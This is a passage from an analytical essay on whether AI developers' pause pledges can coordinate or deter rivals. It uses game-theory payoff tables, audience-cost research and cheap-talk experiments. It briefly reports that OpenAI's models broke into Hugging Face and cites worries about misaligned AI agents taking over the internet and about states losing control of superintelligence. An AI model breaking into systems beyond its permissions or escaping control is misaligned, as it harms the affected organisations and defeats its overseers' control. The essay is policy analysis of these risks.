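Schelling used the term focal point for a choice that people make because each expects the others to make it. Two people who agreed to meet in New York but forgot to say where might both go to Grand Central Station. A published pause could work the same way. If one developer stops for three months at a stated capability level, the others no longer have to negotiate over when to stop or for how long.

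A pledge that nobody can check can move only companies that would like to stop together. Suppose each of two developers gets 4 if both pause, 2 if both carry on, 0 if it pauses alone, and 3 if it carries on alone. Each would rather pause if the other does, but will do so only if it thinks the chance of that is more than two-thirds. A pledge that raises its estimate from a half to three-quarters would be enough. But if carrying on alone is worth 5, neither will pause, however sure it is that the other will. The statements by Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis fit the first set of payoffs, though they committed neither company to anything.

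*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a similar hope. Well-meaning companies may be unable to adopt better practices while their competitors ignore them, but signals of good intent could start a positive feedback loop of good behavior. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now have safety frameworks, which is some evidence that companies copy each other. However, writing a framework is much easier than stopping work, so the spread of frameworks is only weak evidence that a pause would spread.

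Copying another company's pause may also carry less legal risk than agreeing to pause together. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might prevent developers from agreeing to stop. The distinction between copying and agreeing is less clear if a company publicly invites others to join in.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped from the beginning to influence the industry by example, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect at times with customers and the media, and thinks people underestimate it because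 it happens without anyone organizing it.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures. It is still plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. His best recent example may be the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. It is hard to know how much Anthropic's example influenced that recommendation.

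A pause is less likely to spread this way. Most researchers join an AI company to build AI, and many own shares in it. In Ruby's story, some of Anthropic's employees look for jobs at other developers, one because he can't bear to sit idle while others build the technology. A rival would have a reason to become more careful if it were losing recruits to a more careful company, but gaining them from a company that has paused gives it a reason to carry on.

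Amodei admits to a tension in his position, because the race to the top works best for the leading company, but a company that leads also speeds up the field. A long pause would give up the lead and some of the influence that comes with it, and he does not recommend one. In June 2026 he wrote that it was encouraging to see Anthropic's peers adopt positions it had advocated for years, but he was writing about policy positions, which are much easier for a company to copy than a pause.

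### The price of a broken pledge

Political scientists use the term audience costs for the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. Fearon argued in 1994 that these costs make democracies' threats more credible, since foreign governments know that the leader would suffer for backing down.

In 2007 Michael Tomz tested whether the public punishes leaders in this way. He asked Americans to judge a president's response to a country that had invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president had promised to stay out and had done so. Others read that the president had threatened to send troops but had not sent them. Since the United States did not fight in either version, any difference in approval had to come from the broken threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had broken the threat, and 72% of respondents said they disapproved because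 the president had said one thing and done another.

A pause pledge is a promise not to do something, so the experiment by Levy, McKoy and colleagues in *Backing Out or Backing In?* is a closer comparison. They gave 2,226 people recruited online a similar story, but in some versions the president promised to stay out and then sent troops.

| What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cited new information |
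|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% | – |
| Threatened to go in, and stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to go in, and went in | 53% | – |
| Promised to stay out, and went in | 41% | 51% |

The penalty for breaking the promise was 12 points, compared with 22 for the empty threat. When the president cited new information, the 12-point penalty shrank to 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI developer can nearly always cite new information, such as a rival's release or evidence that its own tests are unreliable. But Levy and colleagues suspect that people took "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". A pledge with a published capability level and a definite response would leave less room for that reading, so the penalty for breaking it might be larger.

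Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz's result shows that the penalty exists, but not whether it is large compared with the losses from going to war. The same question arises for a developer. If it would lose 8 by pausing and 2 by breaking its pledge, it will break the pledge, and competitors who know this will not believe the pledge. Patell and Guest add that the gains from breaking a pledge could grow enormously as AI becomes more powerful, in which case a developer would be most tempted to break its pledge just as it came due.

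Evidence from real crises is even less encouraging. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945, including Suez and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of audience costs. Leaders usually avoided clear commitments, as when the United States under President Eisenhower said it would respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Voters also cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had been consistent. If that holds for companies, a developer that breaks a pause pledge will lose the goodwill of people who wanted the pause, but not of customers waiting for a better model.

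The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises that ended without war. He argued that even when leaders committed themselves, their opponents took no notice. Slantchev replied that part of this criticism was about the difference between democracies and other governments, which the theory makes no claim about. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, have since found in an experiment with 1,404 Americans that people in a threatened country do recognize that a foreign leader would suffer politically for backing down. Their subjects were members of the public, though, while Trachtenberg was writing about governments.

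The historical evidence may omit the largest penalties for empty threats, because leaders who would face them have good reason not to make such threats. It is fair to conclude that people dislike broken promises, but that this dislike seldom determines what a leader does when the stakes are high.

A pledge is harder to judge if nobody has crossed its tripwire. The developer has lost no revenue and has had no chance to break its word, so a sincere pledge looks the same as an empty one. A pledge can be worth something even if it has cost the developer little so far, since Schelling's house buyer also paid nothing for his bet as long as he kept to his limit. But he had a contract to pay $5,000 if he exceeded it, whereas rivals have to guess what a developer would lose by breaking its pledge.

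### Is this deterrence?

Deterrence, in Schelling's sense, requires the rival to expect some harm if it goes ahead, and a company that stops training threatens none. The company may still persuade a competitor to stop, rather than deter it, if its evidence reveals a frightening danger that existed anyway. It may also set an example for a competitor that wanted to stop but not alone, in which case the two have coordinated.

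Public pressure comes closest to coercion. In Ruby's story, the developers that continue have to explain why they can do safely what Anthropic thinks it cannot. Some might lose staff or face hearings in Congress. They could escape the pressure by stopping, so this would be compellence rather than deterrence. But the company that paused cannot control how hard employees and lawmakers push, or promise that they will stop if a rival complies. The pressure also works only on companies that care what those people think.

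## The view that a pause alone rewards rivals

When a developer stops at its capability tripwire, its rivals keep training and gain on it. Because the pause helps them, the pledge is a promise in Schelling's terms, not a threat.

The more firmly a rival believes a threat, the more reason it has to hold back. But if it firmly believes a pause pledge, it expects the leader to stop at a certain level of capability, so it has more reason to be close behind when that happens.

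Many people who hold this view would like the whole industry to slow down, but they doubt that one company can make that happen by stopping. Some think a lone pause would make AI more dangerous.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic gave the best-known version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. It argued that the total danger depends on every developer. If one stopped to add safeguards while the others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund, who disliked the new policy at first, agree that the problem is real, and had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

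When several rivals are close behind, a pause by one company plausibly leaves most of the danger in place. The claim that the pause would increase the danger is harder to accept. It depends on whether the company is more careful than its rivals and whether its research also makes their models safer, and Anthropic has an interest in believing both.

Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a lone pause would probably fail as a warning. A developer may go a long time unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered such a period in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused during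 such a period would seem to be crying wolf. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat the pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He doesn't rule out a lone pause as an alarm in future, if the evidence and the political conditions are right.

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers made a similar argument in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and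 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Critics responded immediately. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes a former Microsoft executive who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. These objections conflict, since the executive assumes that a pause by one company would be worthwhile, while Catalini doubts that even a pause by all the American companies would be. The executive's complaint is unfair to most of the signatories, who can't make their employers pause. It is fairer to Amodei, who could order a pause, although competitive pressure makes it harder for him to do so.

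Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thinks the American industry should pause only as part of a global pause that includes China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought a global pause was worth trying for, because it might give safety researchers at least another year or two.

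### A race between two developers

A small game shows when these worries are justified. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or pause. A developer gains 10 by getting ahead and loses 10 by falling behind, and both lose 100 if there is a disaster. If they make the same choice, neither gets ahead. The risk of disaster is zero if both pause, *p*₁ if only one races and *p*₂ if both race.

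If its rival pauses, a developer gets 0 by pausing and 10 − 100*p*₁ by racing, so it races if *p*₁ is below 10%. If its rival races, the developer gets −10 − 100*p*₁ by pausing and −100*p*₂ by racing, so it races if *p*₂ − *p*₁, the risk added by its own racing, is below 10 percentage points.

The table gives a developer's average result for three pairs of risks.

| Risk if one races, and if both race | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
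|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% (prisoner's dilemma) | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 |
| 15% and 20% (stag hunt) | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 |
| 5% and 20% (chicken) | 0 | 5 | −15 | −20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. If one binds itself to pause, the other races anyway and gets 5 instead of −10, while the one that paused gets −15 instead of −10. The complaint that a pause rewards rivals is correct here. But the pause also cuts the risk of disaster from 10% to 5%, which benefits everyone outside the two companies. A developer that took their losses into account might pause alone. For instance, if it counted a disaster as a loss of 300, then against a rival that races it would get −25 by pausing and −30 by racing.

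The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, each developer wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. With these numbers, it should pause if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause. If a developer binds itself to pause and its rival believes it, that can give the rival enough reason to pause too, because the rival then gets 0 by pausing and −5 by racing.

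In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each developer likewise wants to do the opposite of its rival. If one commits to pausing, the other has reason to race, because racing alone is worth 5. The profitable commitment is to race, because a rival that was sure of it would pause and get −15 rather than race and get −20. Pausing alone can still be sensible against a rival that will race anyway, since it cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, but it would be a mistake for the developer to announce in advance that it will do so.

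*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Axios also called the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma. But the same race can be any of these three games, depending on risks that nobody has measured. Adding ten percentage points to both risks turns the prisoner's dilemma in the table into a stag hunt. People who think AI is very dangerous should therefore be more hopeful about a pause than people who think it is slightly dangerous, as long as the rivals also think it is very dangerous.

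Rivals may well disagree about the risks, and one skeptic is enough to keep both racing. Suppose one developer believes the risks are 15% and 20%, while the other believes they are 5% and 10%. The less worried developer will race whatever the other does. The more worried one knows this and races as well, because it prefers a payoff of −20 to one of −25.

Some rivals might prefer a race to a pause that everyone joined. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which two players earn 2 each in a round if both choose the unsafe option, but only 1 each if both choose the safe one. Over the whole game, each player earns 59 on average if both always play safe and 68 if both always play unsafe, before counting the chance that a player's accumulated risk wipes out everything. Mutual safety is the better result only if that chance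 is above about 13%. Players who think it is lower prefer that both race, so they face no dilemma, and a pledge by one offers the other nothing it wants. Karnofsky may have had companies with this preference in mind when he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that today's situation doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma.

### If one pause leaves the danger unchanged

In all three examples, a developer that pauses lowers the risk even when its rival races. Anthropic's argument allows for a pause that raises the risk. Suppose the careful developer's work makes the field safer, so that the risk is 10% if both race but 12% if only the careless one does. The careful developer would then get −22 by pausing, compared with −10 by racing. It wouldn't pause even if it cared only about avoiding disaster.

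*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes an intermediate assumption, that a player who waits does not affect the chance of catastrophe. In the game above, this makes *p*₁ equal to *p*₂. A developer facing a racer then runs the same risk whether it races or pauses, but if it pauses it loses another 10 by falling behind. It therefore races whether the loss from a disaster is 100 or a million.

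The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack will probably survive and one that does may suffer retaliation. If a first strike has an even chance of destroying the enemy's missiles, it is worthwhile only if the prize is bigger than the loss from retaliation (ignoring the cost of the strike itself). Doubling that loss doubles the prize needed to justify an attack, so the horror of nuclear war helps to prevent it. The prospect of an AI catastrophe, however terrible, deters a racer only if the racer believes that its own racing makes the catastrophe more likely.

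Amodei himself says that a company at the front speeds up the field, so a pause by the leading developer would probably slow the field somewhat. But a company in fifth place may be right that its pause would change almost nothing.

### "If you race, so will we"

A developer that only pauses has not threatened its rivals. A reciprocal pledge could include a threat that leaves something to chance, because the developer also says that it will race if its rival does. Racing would raise the danger for both companies, much as rocking a boat endangers everyone in it.

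Suppose the developer waits to see what its rival does and then does the same. The rival gets 0 if it pauses, but if it races it gets −10 in the prisoner's dilemma and −20 in the other two games. A rival that believes the developer will match either choice should pause in all three games.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, however, the statement is only a warning, because once the rival is racing, the developer does better by racing too and needs no commitment to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise to stay paused is doubtful, because racing against a paused rival has a payoff of 5.

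"If you race, so will we" is a threat in Schelling's sense only in the game of chicken. The developer would lose 20 by carrying it out and 15 by staying paused. The rival can work this out and may race, expecting the developer to stay paused.

Leaving something to chance can solve this problem. The rival gets 5 if it races alone and −20 if the developer joins in, so it should hold back if it thinks the developer is more than 20% likely to join. A developer that was 20% likely to be drawn back into the race would lose 16 on average, only 1 more than if it were certain to stay out.

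A real company might not have to invent this uncertainty. Its directors may intend to stay paused while investors, large customers and perhaps the government press them to resume, and its chief executive may not know who will win. Schelling thought governments in a crisis were in much the same position. But the same pressures could make the company resume even if its rival has paused, which makes pausing less attractive to the rival.

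In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival's payoff drops from 5 to −10 when the developer joins the race. Ten of those 15 points come from losing its lead and five from the higher risk of disaster. The threat to join therefore works mostly like a shop's promise to match any price cut, which discourages competitors without endangering anybody. In chicken, 15 of the 25 points come from the risk, so the threat more closely resembles Schelling's.

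### Does racing meet the conditions?

A chance threat works only on a rival that fears the disaster. If a rival thinks AI is perfectly safe, it expects to get 0 when both companies race and 0 when both pause, so the threat does not make it worse off. Some industry leaders seem unworried. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called rival companies' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web.

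A developer would also find the threat awkward to make. It would have to convince its rival that the models it is about to train might kill them both, while telling customers and regulators that it builds them safely. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He may be right, but a threat that leaves something to chance requires a real risk of disaster that the developer can't fully control.

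It is also unclear whether the developer would add to the danger by racing. Anthropic can't coherently argue that a careful company makes the race safer by taking part while also using the threat of racing to deter rivals. If Anthropic's participation does make the race safer, a rival that fears disaster should be relieved to hear that Anthropic will race.

Racing comes closer to meeting the requirement that nobody fully controls the danger. OpenAI, for example, did not choose to have its models break into Hugging Face. But the damage was small and the company stopped some of its training afterwards, so a rival might reasonably conclude that developers can still step in before anything terrible happens.

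Although a developer can race a little or a lot, the risk may not rise steadily with how much it races. If most of the danger comes late in the race, when AI systems are doing nearly all the research on their successors, several months of racing before then may add very little risk. Each side could then expect to race safely for now and stop later, like the driver in Schelling's example whose car is safe at any speed below sixty.

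The rival must also be able to escape the danger by complying. It can in a two-way race, but in a race among five or six companies in two countries, a rival that pauses is still exposed to whatever the others build. It might instead speed up, hoping to finish before the developer catches up.

Schelling's rowing boat holds only the two people who are arguing, but a disaster caused by AI would also harm billions of people who have no say in the race. Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each developer and 10,000 for the rest of the world. Raising the risk from 5% to 20% then adds an expected loss of 15 for each developer and 1,500 for everyone else. A developer may therefore be able to bear a threat that everyone else finds intolerable. Nuclear threats also endangered bystanders, but governments made them, and some of those governments answered to voters. A threat that endangers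 bystanders is no less effective against a rival that ignores the harm to them, but it is hard to announce, particularly for a company whose staff joined because of its reputation for caution.

So racing has the form of a threat that leaves something to chance, but it is a poor one when many companies are competing and they disagree about the danger. It would suit a contest between two developers who both fear the danger and are well ahead of everyone else.

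Lifland proposes something similar for governments, a reciprocal pledge in which the pause comes first. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. But Lifland wants any resumption to be as slow as possible without losing to China. Someone making a threat that leaves something to chance would want China to fear the extra danger from resumed development. Lifland wants to keep that danger small, so his resumption is closer to insurance against losing the race.

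### When two states would both pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about countries. It models two states that choose once, at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, but it avoids this risk if it pauses and still wins.

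Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. Losing control is worth −*C*, so if *C* is 5, losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good.

A state should pause against a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1,

and against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

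Here *s*, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, is 0.85, and *L* is the state's chance of losing the race if both sides make the same choice. The advantage from racing, *B*, is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. The higher *σ* is, the less the result depends on capability and speed.

For two equal states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

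The gap between the thresholds is wide because a state gains little safety by pausing alone. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, since the racing state will probably win. If *σ* rises to 0.2, racing gives less advantage and the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The model also has a case in which a pause plainly helps the rival. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced, and *C* is 2. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The leader still prefers to pause, because it remains likely to win and greatly fears a catastrophic loss of control. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

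Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone would probably put *C* far above 9. On the model's assumptions, governments that agreed would already have paused on their own, and none of the leading ones has. Either they don't think the danger is that severe or they think it is much less likely than 15%. Roussel and colleagues accept that perceptions are decisive and argue that alarm is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. Both are signs of worry, but neither obliged anyone to stop. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

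In this model, pausing means developing more carefully, and a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. A state that stopped development entirely would fall further behind, so it would need a higher *C* to justify stopping alone. Both states choose once and simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other. The model can show when a joint pause would last, but it cannot represent a threat that might bring one about.

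### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments can also threaten a rival's AI project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a rival races towards an AI monopoly, other states will disable its project before it succeeds. They would do so because their survival would be in danger if the rival lost control of its AI, and they would be at its mercy if it kept control. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

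Threatening to sabotage a rival's data centers is ordinary deterrence. It works even on a government that thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe, because that government still doesn't want to lose its data centers. The threat "if you race, so will we" wouldn't deter such a government. Companies can't use the same approach, because sabotaging a competitor is a crime.

Sabotage is a deliberate act, so the threat of it leaves nothing to chance, but the aftermath might, because the victim could retaliate and neither government could be sure where the exchange would stop. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence threatens the stability between nuclear powers. They also point out that provoking full-scale nuclear retaliation from the United States would be about as dangerous for a country as letting America build superintelligence. A state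 might therefore hesitate to sabotage an American project, and the Americans might count on that hesitation. The threat of sabotage would then have the same credibility problem that Schelling studied in the case of Berlin.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see why mutual deterrence through sabotage appeals to people who dislike racing, since it would slow both sides down. But they note that AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and hardware. Destroying a data center doesn't destroy the algorithms, and as these improve, a smaller data center that is easier to hide can do the same work. Saboteurs would then have to strike more often, at targets that are harder to find.

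The saboteur also has to judge how close its rival is to success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a possible outcome in which an American project pulls ahead of China without being sabotaged and then fails to produce superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, but China condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. Deterrence has failed to stop the project, and the two countries are on worse terms.

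Amodei prefers an approach that uses less direct force. The Express Tribune reports that in the scenario he finds more realistic than a global pause, democracies slow their own development and constrain China's with security measures and export controls. China also holds back because its leaders fear what AI could do to the Communist Party. The export controls would make it harder for China to race, whatever it believed about American intentions. The rest of the scenario depends on the Chinese government fearing AI for its own reasons, and no American pledge can create that fear.

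## The view that only mutual, verified pledges count

If every developer paused at once, none would gain on the others. But each would stop only if it expected the rest to stop too. Those who insist on verification think announcements can't create that expectation, because a company that intends to race has as much reason to announce a pause as one that intends to stop.

### Why a racer would also announce a pause

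In the stag hunt between two developers, a developer gets 0 if both pause, −5 if it races alone, −25 if it pauses alone and −20 if both race. If its rival pauses with probability *q*, pausing is worth −25(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth −5*q* − 20(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is one half, so a developer should pause only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause.

An announcement would be enough if the rival believed it. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained why the rival shouldn't in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). A developer that secretly plans to race wants its rival to pause, because it will get −5 if the rival pauses and −20 if the rival races. A developer that plans to pause wants the same, because it will get 0 instead of −25. Both would therefore announce a pause. The rival already knew that the developer wanted it to pause, and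 it can't tell from the announcement whether the developer will pause too.

A joint pause is a Nash equilibrium in the stag hunt, meaning a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. Aumann argues that this does not make an agreement to pause self-enforcing, because a player who doubts that the other will pause will still race, and the agreement gives that player no reason to stop doubting.

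In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use two tests for whether a statement about the speaker's plans is credible. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. If a woman wants to eat with a friend and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. In the stag hunt, "we will pause" is self-committing but not self-signaling. In the prisoner's dilemma it is neither, because a developer does better by racing even if its rival believes the announcement and stops.

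Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still "do a good deal" to bring about cooperation. They argued that people usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell had also suggested in 1988 that it might matter whether the speaker makes the announcement before or after deciding what to do. A speaker who has already decided can use an announcement only to influence the listener, while one who has yet to decide and expects to be believed does best to keep her word.

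### Experiments with announcements

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested these ideas on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. In one version of the game, each player earned 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 80. Every player therefore wanted his partner to cooperate, whether or not he planned to do so himself.

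In the main treatment, one player in each pair sent the other a written note saying which option he intended to choose, and then both chose. Each session lasted ten rounds. Players changed partners at random between rounds and never learned who their partners were. In other treatments, Charness ran the game without notes, had senders choose before writing their notes, or used the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

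| Game | Senders who announced cooperation | Of those, how many cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt without notes | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, note before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before note | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with notes | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The notes raised joint cooperation from 16% to 86%, so Aumann's argument predicted these players' behavior poorly. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, in which a player should cooperate only if he thinks the chance of his partner cooperating is above a certain threshold. The threshold ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths, and the results were similar in all three versions. In the developers' game the threshold is only one half, so an announcement does not have to make a developer as confident that its rival will cooperate.

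Notes helped less when the senders had already made their choices. Two of the six groups in that treatment cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped cooperating almost entirely, and the other two remained mixed. On the strictest statistical test, Charness could not distinguish these results from those without notes. In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate and then didn't.

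An earlier experiment gave Aumann more support. For *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Clark, Kay and Sefton recruited 160 people in Manchester and had both players announce their intentions at the same time by computer. The announcements raised joint cooperation only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even when both players had announced that they would cooperate, they did so less than half the time. In a similar game, a player who chose the safe option did not care what his partner did, so Aumann's argument didn't apply. There, announcements raised joint cooperation from 2% to 70%.

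When Charness repeated the first Manchester game in Barcelona, with a written note from only one player, both players cooperated 84% of the time. The payoffs therefore can't explain why the two experiments had different results. People may trust a note more than a message on a screen, two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, or the students may have differed. The Manchester setup is closer to the AI industry in one respect, because several chief executives have said they would stop if the others did.

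### From students to companies

These experiments suggest that people don't dismiss an announcement merely because it serves the speaker's interests. They are weaker evidence about companies, partly because the students knew exactly what their partners stood to gain. A developer has to guess whether its rival is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The rival's announcement doesn't help much, because the rival would announce a pause in either case. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5 instead of −10 if the developer stops.

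Whether a developer should pause after hearing its rival's pledge depends mainly on what it already thought of the rival. Suppose companies kept their word as often as Charness's students, who did so 94% of the time in the stag hunt and 10% in the prisoner's dilemma. If a developer has heard the pledge and thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is in a stag hunt, it should expect the rival to pause with a probability of about 60%, which is enough to make pausing worthwhile. If it puts the chance of a stag hunt at 40%, the probability of a pause falls to about 44%, and the developer should race.

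Companies also plan training runs well in advance, so a chief executive who announces a pause may already have decided whether to keep the pledge. That situation is closer to the treatment in which senders chose first, and rivals cannot see when the executive decided.

The students earned about $10 each and could not build a reputation with a particular partner. Frontier developers have far more at stake but deal with one another for years. Charness thought reputation might make cooperation easier outside the laboratory, but a company that breaks its word loses its reputation only if somebody notices. The students could tell what their partners had done from the points they saw after every round, while developers get no such report on their rivals.

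### Schelling's advice on promises

Schelling suggested that parties who can't see whether a promise is being kept could tie it to something they can see, even if that isn't what they really care about. A man who buys a vote in a secret ballot can't check how the seller voted, so he may have to make the payment depend on whether his candidate wins. Similarly, a company pays its salesmen a commission on sales because it can't measure their effort.

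A visible promise also needs a baseline. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to those without them. It had not decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Schelling thought this made the plan implausible. A pledge to improve AI models more slowly has the same defect, because outsiders don't know how fast the developer would otherwise have gone.

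The other suggestion is to divide a large bargain into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep his money. If both pay in small installments, each can test the other's honesty while risking only one installment.

The same method can help in the prisoner's dilemma between developers. Suppose they divide a pause into ten equal steps, each worth a tenth of the payoffs. A developer that races during the first step while its rival pauses gains 0.5. If the rival notices and both race for the other nine steps, the developer that cheated loses 9 and ends up with −8.5, although it could have had 0 by pausing throughout. The rival ends up with −10.5, only half a point worse than if both had raced from the start. If the rival had committed to the whole pause at once and the other developer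 had raced throughout, it could have been 5 points worse off.

If a pause is split into small steps, each developer can risk the first step even if it has serious doubts about the other developer, as long as it can check what the other did before the second step begins. Small steps still require verification, but they reduce the damage from a breach discovered late.

Nobody can punish a developer for cheating on the last step, so each has a reason to cheat then. Both know this, so they also have a reason to cheat on the step before, and so on back to the first. Leaving the end date open helps, because neither side then knows which step is the last. It doesn't help if a few weeks of secret work could win the race, since the cheater would no longer care about the remaining steps.

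### Phased slowdowns

A post on the forum LessWrong, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, proposes a scheme close to what Schelling advised. Each developer would leave a minimum gap between its major releases. The gap would grow by, say, two weeks after each release until it reached an agreed ceiling, such as 12 or 24 weeks. Release dates are public, so everyone could see whether a developer had kept to the schedule. If one broke it, the others could shorten their gaps again.

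The plan is easy to check because it regulates releases, but a developer could obey it while training better models in private and using them to build their successors. The companies would also have to agree on which releases count, because the post exempts minor updates and a developer might be tempted to describe a major model as a minor one.

Small steps also take time. A developer that started with a six-week gap would take about seven months to reach and complete a 12-week gap, and nearly three years for a 24-week gap. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he was right, the gaps would still be fairly short when the danger arrived. Starting with larger steps would lengthen the gaps sooner, but would require more trust at the start.

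Amodei's own plan also has stages, though they are defined by who takes part. The first is Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the stages need not happen strictly in this order.

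Schelling recommended settling minor matters first for practice, so that each side can show that it understands the value of being trusted. Admitting evaluators is a good candidate because a developer gives up much less by doing so than by pausing. It also gives outsiders a way to check later promises. If a developer only waits two weeks before a release, its rivals learn little about its training.

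### Coordinated pausing

A reciprocal pledge needs rules about who stops, when and for how long. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models. The other developers are told and pause their work on similar models too. The developers then investigate the danger and add safeguards, and nobody resumes until the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

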